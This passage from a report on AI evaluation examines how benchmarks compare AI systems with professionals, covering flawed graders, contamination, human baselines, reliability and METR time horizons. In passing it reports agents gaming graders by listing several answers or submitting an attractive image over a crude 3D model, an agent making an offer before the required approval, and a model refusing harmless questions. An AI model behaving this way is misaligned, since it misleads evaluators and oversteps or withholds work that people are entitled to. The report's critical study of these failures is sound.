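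A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to score changes by the maintainers' standard. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, and a change passes only if it would be fit to merge, given its tests, its scope and the project's conventions. Mercor lists Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on FrontierCode and 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the difference. Still, someone who saw only the 98.2% would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

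Similar problems occur outside code review. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 24 cases in which systems did well on a benchmark but, it argues, failed at what mattered in use. In one, about 40% of the code completions from the programming assistant Copilot contained a known type of security weakness. Tests of whether code works do not check for such weaknesses. The case about AI-generated study notes is less well supported. The paper cites experiments from 2006 and 2011 on how students remember, and infers that such notes "plausibly" harm long-term learning.

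### Automated graders

Expert review is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index. It opens the AI's work and the freelancer's in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted its strictness until it agreed with human judges about the overall success rate of four older systems, which was 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

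| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the two models' success by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90). It could therefore help a developer tell which of two models is better, but not how far either is from a freelancer's performance.

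When most of the work is bad, even a fairly accurate judge can overstate the score a great deal. Suppose that a share p of the work is good, and that the judge wrongly rejects a share a of the good work and wrongly accepts a share b of the bad. The reported score is then:

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If 6.25% of projects are good, and the judge accepts all of those and one in eight of the others, the score will be 18%. That is almost three times the true rate, even though the judge assesses 88% of the projects correctly.

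An automated judge can look accurate when most of the work is good but overrate a weaker system. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of microscope image analysis, a biologist and an automated judge checked the same results against detailed lists of requirements. The judge passed 27% of the items the biologist had failed and failed 7% of those the biologist had passed. Their overall pass rates were still close, at about 75% for the judge and 73% for the biologist, because most items were good and the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. If a weaker system met only 20% of the requirements and the judge made errors at the same rates, the judge would report a pass rate of about 40%.

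The Center for AI Safety thinks its judge failed because judging the projects takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude, but a judge has to open the model to notice that.

Agents can also gain credit by listing several possible answers, one of which may be right. Mercor (2026) changed the judge for APEX-Agents in September so that it no longer rewards this.

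### When the tests reject good work

Scoring can also make AI look worse than it is. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

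The most common fault was tests that required an unimportant detail. One problem is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests cover more than the description does. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two other bugs that the original developer had fixed at the same time.

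METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair failures. They reviewed rejected changes for 27 problems and thought the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one case. The results are compatible because OpenAI selected problems that a good model often failed, which is where one would expect faulty tests. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had submitted one.

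*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a smaller review of other programming tasks, in which engineers checked 58 verdicts by an automated grader and considered 5 definitely wrong. All five were failing verdicts caused by task descriptions that left out details of the original solution. At work, a developer could have asked about those details, or a reviewer could have pointed them out.

Poor tools lower scores too, as they did for the early agents on the Remote Labor Index, so a low score is no more trustworthy than a high one until someone has examined the failures. Hua and colleagues cite an estimate that faults in set-up and scoring can make agent benchmarks overstate or understate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

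### Familiar tasks and new ones

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. A model working only from the problem descriptions would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%, yet Opus 5.5 scores 98.2%. Newer models may be better at guessing what a test requires, but they may also have seen the answers.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned it. This prior exposure, called contamination, raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, so 98.2% could overestimate or underestimate how well the model would do on similar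 problems with clear descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026.

Researchers can look for contamination with held-out tasks, which models have not met in training. Mercor has had experts write 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and the models it lists do worse on these than on the public ones:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | New tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
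| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | −12.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | −17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |

The figures for Opus 4.8 come from an earlier list by Mercor. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the score on the public tasks is the average mark that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gives the work over four attempts. Mercor leaves out seven tasks that would require judging videos or archive files. None of these percentages is a win-or-tie rate against professionals, so the 88.3% for Opus 5.5 doesn't show an improvement on the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro achieved when people compared its work with a professional's.

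Mercor's lists don't show why scores fall on the new tasks. Contamination, harder tasks or stricter marking would each lower scores. On Mercor's 50 new tasks for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.9% to 78.7%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed at about 83% and GPT-5.6 Terra rose by a point. If the new tasks were simply harder, all three scores should have fallen. Familiarity with the public problems probably helped Fable 5, although 50 tasks are too few to say how much.

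New tasks eventually become familiar. Mercor also sells expert-written tasks to AI developers for training, so later models may have been trained on similar work.

### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Even if a score measures an ability well, that ability may matter little in most jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They sampled about 10,300 tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to fields of work and to general activities from O*NET. Two people also classified 90 tasks, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each field with employment and pay.

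Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories in the classification by field and 85.4% of those in the classification by activity. These figures are generous because a single task is enough to cover a category. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. Among activities, the benchmarks concentrated on finding information and working with computers, and rarely tested dealing with other people.

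Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be few management tasks because of a preference for work that is easy to describe and check. It may take a year, for example, to find out whether a manager hired the right person. There was therefore little evidence that AI is either good or bad at management.

The evidence on legal work has grown since then. Harvey LAB, which is not among the 43 benchmarks, has 1,749 legal tasks from 24 practice areas. In Mercor's November results, the best model passed 27.4% of them.

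### Work among colleagues

Most benchmarks of professional work begin after somebody has decided what the task is. Brand and Burnham note that reviewers for the Remote Labor Index made sure the instructions and materials were complete. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, or which of four spreadsheets is the current one. Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents includes some of this work, since the agent has to search old emails and files for the firm's conventions, such as how it usually does a calculation.

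One-shot tests also end when the agent hands in its work, so nobody replies and mistakes have no consequences. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents in a simulated organisation. An agent spends a working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by another language model. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but the hard part is knowing what to tell people, whose approval to get and when to wait.

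In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the schedule and inform the staff, but it must not offer the show's advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule correctly, but it made the offer too early on two of three attempts. In one of those attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it.

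Barres and colleagues scored 566 requirements. On average, agents met 92.8% of those they could meet alone with the information they had. The rate was 76.3% for most requirements that depended on other people, and 61.3% for those that involved keeping confidences or treating colleagues fairly. A test of the technical work alone would have missed most of the best agents' failures.

A high score on other benchmarks is weak evidence that an agent can keep a secret. Across 15 models, Epoch AI's general index of capabilities correlated strongly with performance on the other requirements (0.87) but only weakly with keeping confidences (0.30). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 36 requirements. More reasoning time reduced failures to do something necessary by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

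Language models also tend to overlook such mistakes when they judge the work. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled the day well, without giving them the list of requirements. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the days the agent had failed. In the television example, the models approved the two failed days on every reading, and many of them described the early offer and called it correct.

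These results don't show that people would do better. Professionals who did the same jobs met far fewer of the technical requirements than the average agent, and about as many of the requirements on discretion. But the comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. The researchers also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so agents may do better on ordinary work than the scores suggest. On the other hand, real colleagues may be less patient than simulated ones.

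## Which human is the comparison, and how good and reliable the work must be

Any comparison of AI with people, such as CoworkerBench, has to specify who the people are and how they work. The person may be a trainee or a leading expert, working alone or in a team, with ten minutes or a week, and with or without access to reference books, colleagues and AI. Past disputes over machine translation, the bar exam and medical diagnosis show how much these choices can change the verdict on the same AI system.

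### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that a machine had matched people at translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018), they asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, and their best systems met this definition.

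In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations from the same study. For each text, which was either a single sentence or a whole article, the translators chose the better version, judging either how well it conveyed the Chinese or the quality of its English.

| Question | Text shown | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
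|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The translators' votes on meaning were too close to show a difference when they judged single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they preferred the human version when they judged whole articles. A machine that translates each sentence separately can give one app three different names in the same article, and a judge who sees one sentence at a time won't notice. The translators also thought the human versions were better English, even in single sentences, a question Microsoft had not asked separately.

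Later that year, Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and on sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine.

In 2019, WMT, the annual machine translation competition, began asking judges to score sentences in the context of the whole document. Clients usually order translations of whole documents, so this is the better test for claims that compare AI systems with human translators.

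### GPT-4 against four groups of bar exam candidates

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates have to pass before they can practise. The model's score of 298 out of 400 was high enough to pass, but its percentile also depends on who else took the exam.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the top 10% to figures for the February exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

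| Comparison group | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | – |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Only people in the last group could go on to practise law. Compared with them, GPT-4 was about average overall but weak on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than multiple-choice questions do. The essay percentiles are less certain than the others because Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the method used to mark the essays.

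Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and newer tests such as Harvey LAB use legal tasks instead of exam questions. Even the last row of the table doesn't compare GPT-4 with experienced lawyers. Many such lawyers would probably do badly if they resat the exam without revising, but that wouldn't mean they do worse work for their clients.

### Doctors with and without their usual aids

In mid-2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced that a diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced doctors. The test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system reads a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and then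 commits to a diagnosis. One language model uses the full case file to answer the questions, and another compares the diagnosis with the published one.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five members of a medical panel, including one who looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. In one configuration it solved 79.9% of the cases and ordered about $2,400 worth of tests and visits per case. In another it solved 85.5% at about $7,200 per case. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. They solved 19.9% of the cases on average, with the best solving 41%, and spent almost $3,000 per case.

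All 21 doctors were generalists, although a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, online medical references or AI. Nori and colleagues had good reason for this rule, since the cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. They set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

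Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors in the test had to work without textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues more broadly that the written cases in such studies suit a language model better than a doctor used to examining patients. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged several of these limits themselves. They also asked whether to compare such a system with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

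Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, this time with results for doctors who could look things up. Park Jeong-min (2026), in *"Better than a doctor"*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the new figures:

| Cases | Doctors' aids | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | None | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
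| Emergency department cases | Not stated | 47% | 80% |

When doctors could use textbooks and web search, the gap on the journal cases shrank from 61 percentage points to 47. The missing aids mattered, as the critics said, but accounted for less than a quarter of the gap. The accuracy ratio in the headlines changed more, from four times that of doctors in 2025 to more than twice in Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Nearly all of this change came from the doctors' score.

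It is still a valid objection that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital, a point Park cites from the technology site TechCrunch. The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026) will compare the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors. Reports from October conflict on whether the study has begun.

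Many doctors can now use AI alongside their usual resources, and how much it helps depends on the system and the cases. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) tested three doctors on cases unlike those used to train the paper's specialised system. They diagnosed 44.0% correctly alone, 58.7% with the general model DeepSeek-R1, and 67.3% with the specialised system. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an older trial in which 50 clinicians reasoned no better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources.

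For a claim that AI can replace doctors, a doctor with AI is a more relevant comparison than a doctor without it. A hospital that can buy a diagnostic system can also give it to its doctors, so it needs to know what the doctors add. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), each doctor diagnosed five cases from memory, then reconsidered them with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. This design can separate the effect of the AI system from that of the internet.

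### Typical practitioners, senior experts and teams

The result of a comparison can depend on how senior the people in it are. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports a review of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, which found that AI models diagnosed about as accurately as non-expert doctors but were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Someone could therefore have defended either the claim that AI matched doctors or the claim that it was well behind them. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy and are now old, so the review doesn't show how current systems compare.

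Many studies don't compare the AI with doctors. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* found direct comparisons in only 8 of 71 studies, and the doctors ranged from family physicians to specialists. In one of the eight, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time and three junior neurologists were right 41–49% of the time. A newspaper might report this as AI beating neurologists, and few readers would guess that there were only three, all of them junior.

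One sensible standard is the people who do the work now. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared a medical agent with four board-certified doctors, and also with a group of two senior doctors and four residents, because that mix is typical of German emergency departments. A manager deciding how to staff such a department would learn more from the mixed group, while a patient choosing between the agent and a leading specialist would want to see the agent compared with leading specialists.

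Matching one person is also easier than matching a team. *TasteBench* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two foods a panel of tasters would prefer. The median taster agreed with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs, and the model did slightly better, at 66.1% on the same kind of pairs. But averaging several tasters' opinions cancels out some of their individual quirks, and the model was only about as accurate as two tasters combined. A food company that replaced a panel of twenty with the model would lose accuracy.

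### AI researchers as the standard

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI systems with human experts on how well they choose experiments. It uses eight research problems, such as selecting the best text for training a small language model. The expert or AI system being tested decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Everyone uses the same agent, so a person who programs slowly is not at a disadvantage.

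Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem. The experts had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor and 120 hours overall, the same limits as the models. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

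The main measure is efficiency in the use of computing time:

efficiency = expert's computing time to reach a score / AI's computing time to reach the same score

The score in the formula is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the model took 20 hours to match the best result an expert reached in 40, its efficiency is 40/20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6, but its interval runs from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may have been less efficient than the experts.

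The formula compares the model's average over its attempts with the best human attempt at each problem. This standard is harder to beat than "a typical expert". The best of n people drawn at random from a group will on average be at percentile 100 × n/(n + 1) of that group. With 24 experts and eight problems, there were three experts per problem on average, so the best attempt would be at about the 75th percentile. The experts' results also varied widely, so Opus 5.5's lead over an average expert was probably much larger than its lead over the best.

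Opus 5.5 also cost much less, averaging $282 per attempt against $9,123 for an expert, including salary and computing. But it beat the experts by much less on the quality of the final result than on speed. On a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14.

The conditions probably favoured the models in one respect, because every problem came with a clear score that the researcher could check after each experiment, and real research often lacks one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and no experts worked without the rule, so we don't know how much their efficiency would have fallen.

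The models also had a weakness that the average doesn't show. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. TasteVal provides good evidence that the best AI can outperform experts at choosing experiments on small, well-defined problems. But research jobs include other work, such as choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test because it gives the researcher the problem.

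### How good the work must be

A comparison can also use a fixed level of quality instead of particular people. The MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* asked workers with relevant experience to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks from O\*NET. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would probably see it. A score of 6 or lower meant someone would have to redo or edit the work. Scores of 7 to 9 meant it was usable as delivered, at different levels of quality.

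The July 2026 revision gives these results for all 41 models in the study:

| Required quality | Score | Share of answers that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 7 or higher | 60.0% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 8 or higher | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27.0% |

The same answers can therefore support both the claim that AI does most text-based tasks acceptably and the claim that it seldom does them well. The right threshold depends on the work. A minimally sufficient meeting summary is usually fine, but a contract of that quality may cost the client a lot of money.

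The averages include small and old models, and the best models did better. At the lowest threshold, their success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The data end there, so they leave out more than a year of newer models.

The 27% should be compared with how often human workers would reach the highest threshold, which is also less than 100% of the time. If "average" means the middle of the range, about half of human work is better than average, so a typical worker would reach that threshold about half the time. The gap at that level would then be 23 points, instead of the 73 points that come from comparing with 100%. This is a rough calculation, because the study did not ask the raters to score human work on the same scale. They compared each answer with an imagined average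 worker, whereas GDPval's graders had a professional's actual work in front of them.

The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected a language model to save a worker at least 10% of their time, and they put all the necessary information in the request. The results provide little evidence about physical work or about tasks that require first finding the right file.

Whether an AI system is judged to match a professional can depend as much on the required success rate as on the required quality. By mid-2024, the best models could produce minimally sufficient work 60% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. For an 80% success rate, the estimated task length never exceeded about five minutes during the period studied.

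### Succeeding every time

A success rate of 80% across many tasks doesn't show whether a system will succeed every time it repeats one of them. If it has a probability p of completing a task and the attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is:

pᵏ

An AI system that prepares a certain kind of tax return correctly 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right (0.95²⁰).

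Systems with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they get each kind of task right. A system that is right 90% of the time on each of ten kinds of return will, on average, get eight in a row right for only about 43% of the kinds (0.9⁸). A system that always gets one kind wrong and the other nine right also averages 90%, but it gets all eight right for nine of the ten kinds.

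*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of a question that differ in details such as names or layout but require the same reasoning.

Every model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One wrong answer lowers this chance from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the chances for the four versions gives the chance that all 16 answers for the family are correct.

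The five best of the 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. On average, they had an 86% chance of getting all 16 right. The last column of the table shows what that chance would have been if each model's failures had been spread evenly over all questions and attempts:

| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 right | All 16 right if failures were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
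| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

All five scored much higher than the figures in the last column, so their failures must have been concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times, so it nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

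A small gap between models on a single attempt can also become large when every attempt must succeed. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. A few of Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer harmless questions, and counting those as correct would raise its result from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Concentrated failures are easier to manage only if someone knows where they are. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four versions, it usually had trouble with exactly one version and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. A manager who tried only the other three would have concluded that the models could do this kind of task reliably.

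Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the test is not a sample of everyday or professional work, and failures are more common on it than they would be on ordinary questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. An accountant who works mainly with text and spreadsheets should expect a different failure rate, and would have to repeat real tasks to measure it.

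### How reliable professionals are

People did worse than the best models on single attempts at the same kind of question. Four people answered one version from each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and were right 90.8% of the time. All the mistakes were human error rather than faults in the questions. The selection of questions affected both the human and model scores. Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, which raised the human score from 80.3% to 90.8%.

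None of the four people was asked the same question twice, so their reliability on the main measure is unknown. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, a score of 90.8% would imply about a 21% chance of answering all 16 correctly. If their errors were concentrated in a few families, the chance would be much higher. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, which is the nearest available figure. It applies to an office that gives each job to whoever is free, and it doesn't show how consistent any one person was.

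People are hard to test repeatedly because they remember the questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people on reasoning questions they had got wrong and found moderate consistency between their first and second answers. People, like AI models, seem to make some mistakes by chance and others systematically.

Research on examiners provides better evidence about professionals, since an examiner can mark the same script again months later. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews this work, starting with studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers' marks for identical exam papers differed by dozens of points. In a British exam for hospital doctors, the examiner's strictness alone determined whether the candidate passed or failed in about one in 25 results. When 28 people marked programming assignments using the same criteria, they barely agreed with one another,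 and individuals were inconsistent even when they re-marked assignments they had marked before. The code reviewers in METR's study were similarly inconsistent, accepting only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already approved.

Marking and code review involve judgment, so these results probably exaggerate how inconsistent professionals are on tasks with a clear right answer, such as adding up a client's income. But they do show that perfect consistency is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is less reliable than a professional.

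Professionals also rarely rely on getting everything right the first time. Suppose an accountant makes a serious error in 5% of returns, and a colleague who checks them catches four out of five of those errors. Only 1% of the returns then go out with a serious error, so the firm meets a standard of 99% of returns free of serious errors, which the accountant alone would not. An AI system with the same error rate would meet that standard with the same check, if the colleague were as good at catching the AI's errors as the accountant's.

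## Units for measuring the gap

The same gap can look wide or narrow depending on the unit. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 10% of tax returns and an accountant does so in 5%. The AI makes serious errors twice as often, but it still produces 90 returns without a serious error for every 95 of the accountant's.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, gives the distances between values as well as their order, which is all an ordinal scale gives. A temperature of 20°C is halfway between 10°C and 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit 68 is not twice 50. "Twice as hot" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which has a true zero. Hours, dollars and numbers of errors also form ratio scales.

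| Statement | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| "AI is behind accountants" | Ordinal |
| "System A is twice as far behind as system B" | Interval, because it compares two differences |
| "AI is halfway there" | Interval, with an agreed starting point and goal |
| "AI is half as good as an accountant" | Ratio |

A measurement can be on a ratio scale even when the ability behind it is not. Someone who answers six out of ten maths questions correctly has 50% more correct answers than someone who answers four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better at maths. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which gives this example, argues that every current measure of AI has the same problem. The measures put systems in roughly the right order, but nobody knows whether equal steps on them represent equal differences in capability.

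The problem matters less for narrow claims. If a firm only wants to know how many returns it will have to redo, the number of bad returns measures that directly, and twice as many is twice as bad.

### Tasks passed and comparisons won

The simplest unit is the share of tasks a system passes. Using it to measure the gap assumes that every percentage point is equally valuable, and Lewis gives two cases where that probably isn't true. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 98% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 2% of its attempts would already change the world, and raising that rate would matter less.

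Wins against a professional have a similar weakness. GPT-5.2 Pro's result on GDPval, 60% wins to 26% losses, gives odds of about 2.3 to 1. Odds have a true zero, so one system's odds of winning can be double another's. But long odds can come from a small difference in quality. Lewis gives an example in which Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. With that same gap, an employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often hire Bob.

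### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses hours of human work as the unit. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

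METR next fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling choices:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. It falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI system to fit the curve to its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

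The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is easier to see if we rewrite the formula in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the model would be expected to fail one in five tasks of little more than an hour. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third, so the formula gives the model a 40% chance on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

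The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised, as people often assume. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

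### Recent estimates and their error bars

The estimates below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| System | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
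| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The intervals grow because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

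Seemingly minor choices can also change the result a lot. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the tasks it had made public, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about optimising programs. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This improvement lowered the model's 50% horizon to 9 hours because, without surprising failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

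The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, it is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

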